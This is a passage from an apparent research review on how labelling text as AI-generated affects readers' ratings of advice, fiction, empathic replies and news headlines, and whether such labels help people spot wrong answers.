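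In the first study, with 1,050 people, the AI label lowered ratings of reliability by 0.28 standard deviations and empathy by 0.27, but did not change how easy the advice seemed to understand. Ratings were no higher when the label named both a doctor and AI, which was the true origin, than when it named AI alone. A second study, with 1,230 people chosen to represent the UK population, found the same pattern. Its participants were also at least 0.31 standard deviations less willing to follow the advice when they believed AI was involved.

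At the end of the second study, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. Similar shares did so whether they thought the answers came from a chatbot (18.5%) or a doctor (19.3%). Saving a link takes little effort and may show only curiosity, so this is weak evidence that people would act on the advice.

Since Reis and colleagues had no unlabelled group, their result could reflect distrust of AI, extra trust in doctors or some of each. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* compared texts labelled as AI-generated with texts that had no stated source and found little difference. Trustworthiness averaged 5.21 with the AI label and 5.38 without it. Average ratings of interest, understanding, intention to act on the information and willingness to share it differed by 0.10 or less, and none of the five differences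 was statistically significant. But with 774 participants, the experiment could not rule out a drop in trustworthiness of up to 0.28 standard deviations, the size of the difference Reis and colleagues found for reliability.

Other health research also suggests that the label matters less than the content. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants found advice more credible when it came from "a licensed human nurse" than from either of two AI sources, but the source mattered less than whether the advice seemed intuitive. The label's effect can also depend on whether the text is true. The Debrief, a science news site, describes an experiment with 433 people in which an AI label made accurate health posts less credible but often made false ones more credible.

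Böhm and colleagues ran two further experiments, with 501 and 800 participants, in which people read ChatGPT's advice on a personal goal such as saving money or exercising more. Only some of them learned that an AI had written it. As with the advice on societal problems, those who knew rated the author as less competent (5.24 vs. 5.67 in one experiment and 5.32 vs. 5.62 in the other) but rated the advice itself about the same.

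A statistically nonsignificant result may only mean that a study was too small, so Böhm and colleagues also tested whether their data could rule out an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations or more. The data ruled out such an effect on ratings of the advice in both experiments, but not on willingness to follow it, so a modest effect on willingness, like the one for medical advice, remains possible.

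*Me vs. the machine?* reached a different conclusion about the advice itself. Its third study gave all participants the same advice from ChatGPT, but told some that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from another online worker. Those told it came from ChatGPT rated it less effective, lower in quality and less authentic, and recommended relying on it less. An anonymous online worker has no obvious authority, so professional prestige can't explain the human label's advantage here.

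In an experiment with professional readers, an AI label may have raised ratings of AI-written text. Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026, *Man vs. machine*) recruited 366 people in 11 countries through the contacts of a food policy research institute. Each person read a blog post about a research paper, written either by researchers or by GPT-4, and received a true or false statement about who wrote it. Readers rated the AI-written posts slightly lower when they believed researchers had written them, and an AI label almost completely removed this disadvantage. Neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level, and the label had no detectable effect on whether readers expected to engage further with the research.

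This label may have done no harm because it stated that a team of researchers had used AI to generate the post, had reviewed and edited it, and took "full responsibility" for it. Altay and Gilardi similarly found no penalty for headlines when readers learned that a journalist had written the article and AI had only polished it. But a doctor's involvement did not help the medical advice, so naming a responsible person is not always enough. The difference could also come from the readers, since more than 80% of those in the blog experiment had at least a master's degree.

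### Stories and poems

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, the largest body of evidence on a single kind of text. In most of them, people read a poem or a short piece of prose by ChatGPT and were told that either AI or a person had written it. The label described the person as "a poet" in the first experiment and usually as "a participant in a prior study" after that. According to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works, the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, or about 0.3 points for a text that would otherwise score 5 out of 7.

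Much of the series tested conditions that might change this penalty. The penalty did not consistently depend on whether the text was in the first or third person, whether readers judged its artistry or its coherence, or whether they had just read an article about AI's impressive abilities. Giving the AI a name and a human description made the penalty larger in one experiment, but not in two later ones that used similar or stronger descriptions.

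The subject of a story did not reliably change the label's effect either. In one experiment, an AI label lowered ratings of creativity and enjoyment less when the characters were aliens, but a follow-up did not reproduce this. That casts some doubt on a 2024 experiment by Messingschlager and Appel, cited by Appel, Malecki and colleagues. In that experiment, an AI label made readers feel less absorbed in stories set in the present day but had a smaller effect on science fiction.

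The final experiment used prize-winning stories written by people, so low-quality AI writing cannot explain the penalty. The 1,572 readers rated a story's appeal 0.39 points lower both when they thought AI had written it and when they thought a person had written it using an AI model.

An earlier preprint by the same researchers, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), found that an AI label had no meaningful effect on ratings of either creative or descriptive short stories. Raj withdrew the preprint in June 2024. The later experiments used newer models and different texts, so it is hard to say why the results changed.

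*Know Your Author* also found no significant effect, but it was too small to contradict the larger series. Anthropic's model Claude wrote all the stories, each about 200 words long, and they were labeled as the work of either Claude or "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer". Average ratings on a 7-point scale were 0.20 lower under the AI label. With about 80 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from a drop of roughly 0.64 to a rise of 0.24. That range includes zero and, if the two scales are similar, the 0.39-point drop for prize-winning stories.

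Readers may prefer the AI's writing even when they penalise the AI label. In the first study in *Bot or not*, which used a crossed design, 1,498 people rated an AI-generated story as better and more absorbing than a human one, and rated either story higher when they believed a person had written it. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) describes a larger version of this research, with 1,682 participants, in which the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement.

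### Why the effects differ

The table below lists results for single texts, including some from earlier sections. Where possible, it gives the change in standard deviations (SD) as well as in points on the study's own scale.

| Text | AI label compared with | What people rated | Change under the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice (Reis and colleagues, first study) | Human doctor | Reliability | −0.28 SD |
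| Informational texts (*Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*) | No stated source | Trustworthiness | −0.17 points (−0.14 SD), not significant |
| Advice on personal goals (Böhm and colleagues) | No stated author | The advice | Less than 0.1 SD, not significant |
| Advice on personal goals (Böhm and colleagues) | No stated author | The author's competence | −0.30 and −0.43 points (about −0.3 and −0.4 SD) |
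| Short story (Abel and Johnson) | Named human author | Quality | −0.28 SD |
| Very short stories (*Know Your Author*) | Named human author | Average of four ratings | −0.20 points (−0.14 SD), not significant |
| Prize-winning stories (Raj and colleagues) | Earlier participant | Appeal | −0.39 points |
| News headlines (Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues) | Human reporter | Accuracy | About −0.07 SD |

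The AI label lowered ratings most for stories and medical advice and least for headlines, but these differences may not be due to the type of text, because the studies also differ in their labels, questions and participants. Studies that varied only the text mostly found small differences in the label's effect. Zhu and colleagues got similar results for paragraphs, summaries and persuasive texts. Böhm and colleagues found that the AI label reduced the author's rated competence by a similar amount across five societal problems, from fake news to pandemic preparedness. However, the texts within each of these studies were fairly alike, and neither study asked the same people to rate texts as different as an answer about tax and a love poem.

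The account by Qin and colleagues also explains the results poorly. It holds that people favour AI when it seems more capable than a person and the task doesn't require attention to an individual's circumstances. This fits the penalty for medical advice. But in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, news summaries showed the largest effect of the three tasks, even though summarising news doesn't depend on anyone's circumstances and people might expect AI to do it well. That experiment isn't a direct test of the account, because it did not measure how capable participants thought AI was.

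The effect of a label seems to depend more on the question participants answer than on the kind of text. In some experiments, an AI label lowered ratings of the author's competence but barely changed ratings of the advice. An AI label also made medical advice seem less reliable but not less clear. When Zhu and colleagues asked which text better supported an argument, labels strongly affected the answer. But labels made no significant difference to persuasion itself in the policy-message experiment that Stanford HAI describes. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* lists its four topics, which included drug imports and pay for college athletes. A label may therefore change people's opinion of an argument more than it changes the argument's influence on them. The labels in that experiment described the authors as an "expert AI model"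 and a human policy expert, which could also have narrowed the gap.

Some of the variation in results probably comes from what researchers compare the AI label with. The studies of informational texts and personal advice compared it with texts that had no stated author, and found little or no effect on ratings of the text. Studies that compared it with a human label more often found a penalty, as we would expect if the human label itself raises ratings.

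Leaving out the author can also lower ratings, which would hide a penalty for AI. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants ranked comments with no stated source last, well behind those by a human or by a human with AI assistance, and many described undisclosed sources as suspicious. However, participants stated these preferences when asked directly about sources, and people who aren't thinking about authorship may not notice that a label is missing.

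The effect of a label may also depend on evaluators' attitudes to AI. In *Know Your Author*, people with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend a story under the human label, but people with a high opinion of AI showed no such difference. Raj and colleagues found no consistent difference between people who were more and less familiar with AI tools, but people can be familiar with AI and still dislike it.

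### Whether the penalty is shrinking

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment from before large language models in which people preferred news articles they believed a person had written to identical ones labeled as computer-written. Yet the computer-written articles had scored higher for credibility when readers did not know the source.

There is little sign that the penalty has faded since. Raj and colleagues ran their experiments between March 2023 and June 2024 and still found the penalty at the end. *The human-authorship halo* found a preference for human labels in data from April to June 2025. Of the studies published in 2026, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* and the larger version of *Bot or not* also found that people favoured a human label, while *Know Your Author* found no reliable difference. However, a study's publication date can be much later than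 its ratings. Keenan and colleagues published their blog experiment in March 2026 but collected the data between October 2023 and March 2024.

Good experiences with AI could reduce the penalty over time. Böhm and colleagues let people choose an adviser after they had rated an AI answer and a human one. Learning which answer came from AI made people more likely to choose the AI only if they had rated its answer higher. Ratings of a text may respond differently from the choice of an adviser. Michigan Ross reports that Raj and colleagues consider it an open question whether the penalty will persist, shrink or reverse as AI-generated writing becomes more common.

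The clearest way to detect a trend would be to repeat the same experiment at regular intervals with the same texts, labels and questions, and none of these studies did that. Even the series by Raj and colleagues changed its texts and its main rating scale. It can show that the penalty did not vanish within 15 months, but a gradual decline of, say, 25% would be hard to distinguish from the effect of those changes.

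## Why raters mark down text they believe a machine wrote

Readers may give a paragraph a lower rating under an AI label for any of several reasons. They may doubt that an AI knows enough to get the answer right, or think the writing took no effort. They may feel that nobody meant the words, or dislike having no one to hold responsible for mistakes. Or they may have nothing against AI text but give extra credit to text by people.

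These explanations are hard to separate because the words "written by ChatGPT" can suggest less expertise, effort, sincerity and responsibility all at once. A good test would change one of these and leave the rest alone:

| Explanation | Experiment that would isolate it | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts about competence | Keep the AI label and tell some readers how accurate the AI has been on similar questions | A good record shrinks the penalty |
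| Less effort | Keep the AI label and vary the work described, from a single prompt to a day of revision | More work shrinks the penalty |
| Less authenticity | Present the same text as the author's own experience or as an invented example | The penalty is larger for the author's own experience |
| No one accountable | Keep the AI label and vary whether a named person answers for errors | A responsible person shrinks the penalty |
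| Bonus for human work | Add a group of readers who see no label | The human label raises ratings and the AI label leaves them unchanged |

Researchers have run the last of these several times, but mostly have only indirect evidence on the others.

### Competence, effort, authenticity and responsibility

Raters do doubt AI's competence, but experiments by Böhm and colleagues showed that these doubts need not lower the rating of the text. In the series by Raj and colleagues, reading about AI's impressive abilities did not reduce the penalty for stories attributed to AI. However, general praise for AI is weaker evidence of competence than a record of accuracy, and competence probably matters more for medical advice than for fiction.

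Raj and colleagues also asked readers how authentic, meaningful or effortful a text seemed. They then used mediation analysis to test whether the AI label still predicted lower ratings when one of these perceptions was held constant. In every experiment that measured authenticity, holding it constant removed the penalty or most of it. Perceived effort explained at least as much of the penalty in the experiments that included it, and holding it constant sometimes turned the penalty into a bonus. A feeling that AI threatens human identity did not explain the penalty. The researchers favour authenticity as the explanation, and Michigan Ross quotes their view that people see creative work by machines as "relatively inauthentic and therefore less worthy of their appreciation".

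Mediation analysis cannot show that lower perceived authenticity causes lower ratings, because the researchers randomly assigned only the label, not how authentic readers found the story. A reader who dislikes the idea of an AI story may mark it down on every question, including the one about authenticity. Consistent with such a general dislike, the label lowered nearly everything the researchers measured, from emotional impact to how much readers liked the author. Some of the measures, such as the story's "worth", are also so similar to a quality rating that they would almost inevitably account for it.

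Evidence is mixed on whether raters mark down AI text because no person takes responsibility for it. Naming a person alongside the AI did not help the prize-winning stories or the medical advice studied by Reis and colleagues, but neither label said that the person would answer for errors. The label on the blog posts studied by Keenan and colleagues did say so, and it did not lower ratings. Showing whether that statement made the difference would require an experiment that gave readers the same text and included the statement in the label for only some of them.

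### A penalty for AI or a bonus for people

*Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) included a group of raters who saw no authorship labels, to test whether people mark AI work down or human work up. Ten professional writers from a large consulting firm and GPT-4 wrote texts of under 100 words for five products, such as an air fryer, and five campaigns, such as one for recycling. Some texts came from a professional writer or GPT-4 working alone. For others, a writer could use or edit GPT-4's text, or GPT-4 could use or edit a writer's.

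Each of the 1,203 participants read ten texts produced in one of these four ways. One group was told nothing about authorship. A second group learned about all four ways but not which one had produced the texts they read. The third group learned how each text was produced. All the labels were true. Participants rated their satisfaction with each text from 1 to 7 and stated how much of a $1,000 budget they would pay to use it.

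The table shows average satisfaction. Each figure in the last column is the average in the first column plus the change that Zhang and Gosline estimated.

| Who wrote the text | Authorship not mentioned | AI mentioned as a possible author | Author disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4.93 | 4.80 | 5.02 |
| Expert, with GPT-4's text | 4.95 | 4.99 | 4.95 |
| GPT-4, with an expert's text | 5.23 | 5.22 | 5.31 |
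| GPT-4 | 5.29 | 5.12 | 5.24 |

Disclosing that an expert had worked alone raised satisfaction by 0.09 points and the price participants would pay by about 20%. Disclosing that GPT-4 had worked alone lowered satisfaction by 0.05 points, but neither this change nor those for the two kinds of joint work were statistically significant. Zhang and Gosline conclude that people favour human work and are not averse to AI. Even with this advantage, the experts' texts were not rated higher than GPT-4's.

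The evidence for a bonus without a penalty is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The 95% interval for GPT-4's texts runs from a drop of about 0.15 to a rise of 0.05, so the penalty could be as large as the experts' bonus of 0.09. Elsewhere in the paper, a difference of 0.36 between two groups of similar size has a t-value of 5.65, which implies a standard error of about 0.064. With that standard error, the experts' bonus could also easily be chance, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because each person rated ten texts.

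The answer also depends on the baseline. Readers who knew that AI might be involved gave lower ratings to the texts by experts alone and by GPT-4 alone than readers who had heard nothing about authorship. Readers who knew the author rated the experts' texts 0.22 points higher than this more suspicious group did, and GPT-4's texts 0.12 points higher. If people increasingly suspect AI in what they read, the suspicious group may be the more realistic baseline, and part of a human label's value may come from removing that suspicion.

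Participants may also have given the bonus for expertise, since they knew that the human writers came from "one of the world's best consulting firms". Zhang and Gosline argue that this prestige cannot explain the result, because satisfaction did not rise among readers who knew that such experts had written some of the texts. But those readers did not know which ones, so they had no reason to rate any particular text higher. A label naming an ordinary person would better test whether people favour human work as such.

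Böhm and colleagues found that people rated the AI author as less competent. This is compatible with higher ratings for human texts, because learning that an AI wrote something may lower people's opinion of the author, while learning that a respected professional wrote it raises their opinion of the text.

### Emotional support

People who share a painful experience usually want both a well-written reply and someone who understands and cares about them, so emotional support is the hardest case for anyone who thinks authorship should not matter.

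In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply from a person or an AI, under a true or false label. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than replies from untrained human responders did, but the AI label made them feel less heard. The two effects were similar in size, according to USC (2024), the researchers' university, so with true labels people felt about equally heard by the AI and by a person. The label's effect was smaller among people with a more positive view of AI.

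*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies, but some were labelled as human and others as AI. Participants rated the replies labelled as human as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The result held across different reply lengths, waiting times and language models.

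To make the label believable, the researchers in the first of these studies had participants write about a recent emotional experience and then wait a minute while an AI or another participant supposedly wrote a reply. The human label raised perceived empathy by 0.34 standard deviations. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with Google's newer model Gemini 2.5 Flash and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations among 272 people. People found the replies highly empathic under both labels, rating them 9.15 out of 10 with a human label and 8.46 with an AI label.

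The AI label lowers ratings of some kinds of empathy more than others, which helps to distinguish the explanations. Zhao found that the label clearly lowered ratings of how much a reply shared the person's feelings and cared about them. Ratings of how well it understood them fell less, and that drop could have been due to chance. Rubin and colleagues also found that the label mattered most for replies that emphasised sharing feelings and caring. If raters mainly doubted the AI's competence, ratings of understanding should have fallen at least as much. The results fit better with a belief that AI cannot truly feel, care or be emotionally invested in a relationship, which Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) describe. This is close to the authenticity explanation, since caring words seem insincere if the author cannot care.

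Suspicion can also affect ratings of replies labelled as human. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, participants who believed that AI had helped write a "human" reply found it less empathic. Either the suspicion lowered the rating, or a reply that felt cold made people suspect AI. Zhao found no clear relationship, but in a much smaller sample.

People judging support meant for someone else react to labels too. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, showed people descriptions of good and bad experiences, each with one human and one GPT-4 reply. In one experiment, the human replies came from online participants selected for their compassionate writing. GPT-4's replies led by 0.65 points on a 5-point compassion scale without labels and by 0.27 with true ones, and the share of choices that went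 to GPT-4's reply fell from 68% to 57%. In another, the human writers were trained volunteers from a crisis line. With labels, GPT-4's lead fell from 0.83 to 0.38 points and its share of choices from 74% to 62%.

Labels therefore cut the AI's lead by more than half but did not remove it. Since no labels were false, the reduction could come from a penalty for AI, a bonus for human writers or both. Professional training may not protect raters from the effect. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes an experiment in which 84 graduate students in clinical psychology rated AI-written support higher for empathy until they learned that a machine had written it.

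The raters' being onlookers may not fully explain the AI's remaining lead, because recipients can also give higher ratings to replies they know are from an AI. An onlooker can recognise a compassionate reply without needing anyone to care about them, whereas the people in the experiment by Yin and colleagues were reading replies to their own problems. But in the last of the four studies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants also received replies about their own lives. They described situations and chose whether a person or an AI should respond to each. They rated the AI's replies 0.26 points higher on a 7-point scale, both for empathy and for how heard they felt. People probably chose the AI for situations in which they expected it to help, so the comparison is not a fair one.

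The same studies complicate the effort explanation. Participants knew who had written each reply and still thought the AI had put in more effort, by 0.23 to 0.78 points on a 5-point scale. Wenger and colleagues suggest that people may have answered as if the AI were human. The result is also consistent with the findings on fiction, where readers saw the same text under both labels, because a detailed AI reply can seem to have taken more effort than a brief human one but less than if it had been labeled human.

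Perceived effort also seemed to matter more when it came from a person. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with a rise of 1.00 in empathy ratings for human replies but only 0.59 for AI replies. We would expect this if people take another person's effort as a sign that the person cares about them, but a machine's effort mainly as a sign that the answer is thorough.

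### Is it a mistake to rate identical words differently?

Many researchers call the label's effect a bias. Zhang and Gosline define bias as a change in how people evaluate the same content once they know who made it, and Yin describes the results on feeling heard as "a bias against AI". The argument is that the label doesn't change the text, so identical words should get identical ratings.

This argument works well when an answer's success depends only on its words. A computer program either runs or doesn't, and a summary either includes the main point or leaves it out, whoever wrote it. Clarity also depends only on the words, and raters seem to treat it that way, since the AI label did not make medical advice seem harder to understand.

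It works less well when the meaning or truth of the words depends on the author. A person can truthfully write "I lost my father last year too", but a chatbot can't. An apology means little unless it comes from whoever caused the harm or someone who can speak for them. In these cases the label gives raters a fact about the answer that they can't get from the text.

Wenger and colleagues describe critics of AI empathy who argue that human empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort, which shows recipients that they matter to someone. On this view, a sympathetic reply can lose value when labelled as AI, even if every sentence in it is true. Ovsyannikova and colleagues acknowledge that raters may be legitimately sceptical of a system that cannot feel or care. Anat Perry, who worked on the study by Rubin and colleagues, warns in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the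 Age of AI* that messages may stop seeming sincere if people come to assume that AI wrote all of them.

Defenders of AI empathy reply that what matters is whether recipients feel comforted and understood. This is a good reason to offer AI support to people who benefit from it, but it does not show that the label's effect is a mistake. If we judge a reply by how the recipient feels, someone who feels less heard after learning that an AI wrote it has received less from it. There is a stronger case for calling onlookers biased if the label changes their ratings when they were asked only how compassionate the wording is.

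Neither argument quite fits factual advice that the reader cannot check. A recommended dose is right or wrong whoever wrote it, but the author's identity can be evidence about which is more likely. If chatbots made more errors than doctors on such questions, readers could reasonably trust a chatbot's answer somewhat less. They would be mistaken to discount it by more than the difference in accuracy justifies, or to keep discounting it after confirming that it is correct. Participants in experiments with false labels may reason sensibly and still misjudge the text, because the researchers have given them false evidence.

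Readers can judge a story's plot and style from the text, but some also value fiction as one person's attempt to communicate with another. If they value this highly, they should be willing to give something up for it. But in Abel and Johnson's experiment, even the 36% of participants who said they valued human writing more offered nothing extra for it.

People's choices match their stated values better for emotional support than for fiction. Participants in the four studies by Wenger and colleagues chose a human reply only 57% to 62% of the time, even though they gave up nothing by doing so. *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), a review of this research, reports that people prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it. The argument that a reply's value depends on someone having meant it is therefore better supported for comfort than for fiction. A developer collecting ratings of comforting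 replies has to decide whether that value should count.

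## Whether an AI label helps people catch wrong answers

The lower ratings people give AI-labelled text would be useful if they fell mainly on wrong answers. A label might prompt readers to check claims they would otherwise accept, or it might make them suspicious of everything, so that they reject more correct answers as well as more errors. The average rating falls either way, so distinguishing the two effects requires an experiment that varies both the label and the correctness of the answer.

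### Suspicion and discernment

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates these two changes. Let H be the share of wrong answers that raters reject, and F the share of right answers that they reject. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well raters tell the two apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If raters reject right and wrong answers equally often, d′ is 0.

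The formula assumes that each answer gives a rater some impression of how wrong it is. Wrong answers give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves. The rater rejects every answer whose impression is above some threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The *criterion*, c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2, is the position of the threshold, and a lower c means that the rater rejects answers more readily.

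Suppose that raters with no label reject 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The table compares them with raters whom an AI label has made only more suspicious, and with raters whom it has made only more discerning (all the numbers are invented):

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| AI label adds suspicion | 70% | 28% | 1.11 | 0.03 |
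| AI label adds discernment | 66% | 16% | 1.41 | 0.29 |

The suspicious raters catch the most errors, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones has hardly changed. If 10 of every 100 answers are wrong, they catch seven errors and reject about 25 right answers, while raters who see no label catch six errors and reject 18 right answers. In a study that used only wrong answers, the label would appear to help because the extra rejections of right answers would not be measured.

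Suspicion can still be sensible if a bad answer could poison someone, because catching one more bad answer is then worth rejecting seven more good ones. It also makes more sense if AI answers are wrong more often. In preference data, though, suspicion can do harm without any benefit. When both answers in a pair carry an AI label, equal suspicion of both doesn't change which one a rater prefers. When only one does, suspicion makes the rater more likely to prefer the other, even if that one is wrong.

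Training can help people tell AI-generated images from real ones. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), participants studied 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones. Their sensitivity to the difference then rose by 0.36, while their criterion, or bias toward one answer, moved by only 0.12, which was within chance. The training taught people what to look for, which an authorship label does not do. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, a source label gives an item's category but no evidence about the item itself.

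### True and false headlines

Altay and Gilardi ran one of the clearest tests. In their first experiment, 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines, half for true stories taken from mainstream news outlets and half for false stories taken from fact-checking websites. For each story, some participants saw the original headline and others saw a version by ChatGPT. Without labels, participants rated true headlines 1.32 points higher for accuracy than false ones on a 6-point scale, so they could already tell them apart fairly well.

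Labelling the ChatGPT versions as AI-generated lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, so the gap between their ratings changed little. Original headlines falsely labelled as AI-generated were also rated less accurate, and if anything the drop was slightly larger for the true ones.

Another group saw a "False" label on the false headlines only. The label lowered accuracy ratings of those headlines by 0.58 points and did not clearly change ratings of the true ones, which implies that the gap between true and false headlines grew from about 1.3 points to 1.9. The AI label could not help readers separate true headlines from false ones in this way, because Altay and Gilardi used equal numbers of true and false headlines from each origin. If AI-generated headlines were more often false than human-written ones, as they may be on some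 websites, a correct AI label would give readers some information about truth.

Participants did not treat "AI-generated" as equivalent to "false", since the AI label had only about a third of the effect of a "false" label. In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi asked participants what the AI label meant. Participants agreed most that AI had written the whole article (5.11 on a 7-point scale) and least that it had chosen the topic (3.29) or checked the facts (3.63). A lack of human supervision may be a reason to trust a source less, but it doesn't help readers identify which of its headlines are false.

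Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in two experiments on headlines. Participants were more likely to reject a headline when it was attributed to AI, whether it was true or false.

A label can also affect items that don't have one. When fact-checkers put warnings on only some false stories, readers may take the others to be true, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Altay and Gilardi tested for this effect with AI labels and found no clear change in ratings of unlabelled headlines in either experiment.

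### Accurate and inaccurate health advice

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 medical questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer them too. Four physicians judged the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. The researchers then chose 30 of its more accurate answers, 30 of its less accurate ones and 30 answers by doctors.

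Without labels, people had difficulty spotting the less accurate answers. In an experiment, 96 participants called 87% of the less accurate answers valid, compared with 95% of the more accurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers.

In the next experiment, 100 people each rated ten answers after reading that all of them came from a doctor, from AI or from a doctor assisted by AI. The shares of GPT-3's answers that participants called invalid give the following sensitivities:

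| Label | Less accurate answers rejected | More accurate answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (earlier experiment) | 13% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Doctor | 14% | 4% | 0.7 |
| AI | 12% | 5% | 0.5 |

The AI label did not make participants better at rejecting poor answers. Each share in the labelled conditions is based on only about 110 ratings, so the difference between 0.5 and 0.7 could easily be due to chance, and the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement.

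The AI label lowered average trust more for the more accurate answers than for the less accurate ones, which is the opposite of what would help people catch errors. On a 5-point scale, trust in the more accurate answers averaged 4.55 under the doctor label and 4.10 under the AI label. For the less accurate answers, it averaged 4.09 and 3.93, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI label narrowed the gap in trust between better and worse answers from 0.46 points to 0.17, but Shekar and colleagues did not report a test of whether the two drops differed. Participants' willingness to follow the less accurate advice averaged 3.69 under both labels.

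Some of the "inaccurate" answers may not have been very inaccurate. An answer could fall into this group if most of the physicians marked it "maybe", meaning that its content was debatable or depended on the situation. The physicians also knew that AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated the full set without knowing the source, GPT-3's answers averaged 8.11 for accuracy on a scale from 3 to 9, close to the doctors' 8.24. Three of the original physicians, who knew the source, gave GPT-3's answers 7.00 and the doctors' answers 8.12. The two groups may have had different standards, but they scored the doctors' answers almost equally, so knowing the source probably lowered the scores of GPT-3's answers. The label may therefore have influenced the accuracy ratings that Shekar and colleagues used to test the public.

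Two experiments with Chinese participants, both from the spring of 2024, reached different results. Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, showed 800 people health news and food advertisements, some accurate and some not. Half of the participants saw the label "Content generated by AI" on every item. On a 7-point scale, accurate items scored 1.16 points higher than inaccurate ones without the label and 1.13 points higher with it. The label made essentially no difference to how well people told accurate items from inaccurate ones or to how suspicious they were overall.

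The label did have a small but statistically significant effect on willingness to share, lowering ratings of accurate items by about 0.18 points and raising those of inaccurate ones by about 0.10. However, Li and Yang recruited everyone in the labelled group before starting on the unlabelled group, so they did not assign people at random in the usual sense. People had also written all the accurate items and AI the inaccurate ones, so true origin and accuracy varied together.

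The Debrief describes the other experiment, which had 433 participants. Each read eight posts about food safety and disease, four accurate and four misleading, all written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Some posts carried a red notice that the content had been "detected as being generated by AI". On a 5-point scale, the notice lowered the credibility ratings of accurate posts by about 0.2 points and raised those of misleading posts by about 0.7. Accurate posts scored about 0.8 points higher than misleading ones when neither had the notice, but no higher when both did.

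The researchers suggest that the notice made false claims seem objective because many people think of machines as impartial. That does not explain why accurate claims became less credible, which they suggest happened because people think of AI as cold and poor at explaining things. The study used only four misleading posts, so the result could also depend on something particular to those texts. I would not treat it as typical unless it were repeated with a larger set of claims.

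The next table shows how the AI label changed ratings in the experiments that give separate figures, or at least a comparison, for right and wrong content:

| Experiment | What people rated | Change for right content | Change for wrong content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | Accuracy, 6-point scale | About −0.2 | About −0.2 |
| Shekar and colleagues (compared with a doctor label) | Trust, 5-point scale | −0.45 | −0.16, not significant |
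| Li and Yang | Accuracy, 7-point scale | −0.02, not significant | +0.01, not significant |
| Weibo-style posts | Credibility, 5-point scale | −0.2 | +0.7 |

In these experiments, AI labels never lowered ratings of wrong content more than ratings of right content. They would have done so if they helped people tell the two apart.

### When the label is itself evidence

Learning that AI generated an image of a flooded street removes its value as evidence of a flood, but a written argument for a flood barrier is just as strong if AI wrote it. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' central claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Some of that reduction is justified, since a careful reader would stop counting the image as evidence.

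A claim can be true even if the picture beside it is artificial, and readers may forget this. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes a study that paired true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. Participants relied on the labels when judging whether claims with AI-generated images were true, but the labels did not change their overall tendency to call claims false. If people believe labelled posts less and unlabelled posts more, the two changes can cancel out in the average, even though a false claim next to a real photograph becomes more convincing.

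### Lower ratings, closer checking and influence

A reader can rate an AI-labelled answer half a point lower without reading it more carefully. Evidence of closer checking would have to come from what readers do, such as looking up a claim or identifying the wrong sentence. The experiments described earlier offer little such evidence. Readers of the short story spent no more time on it when it was labelled as AI. Participants in the translation experiment made about one more correction to texts labelled as AI, but the count doesn't show whether they fixed real errors or changed sentences that were already fine.

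Even if an AI label made people pay closer attention, they might not judge answers better. Li and Yang cite an experiment with brain recordings in which AI labels seemed to make people process news more deeply and find it less credible. Someone who thinks harder about a claim but cannot check it may doubt it whether or not it is true. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), who studied how to teach people about generative AI, also note that some popular measures against misinformation reduce false beliefs but increase general scepticism.

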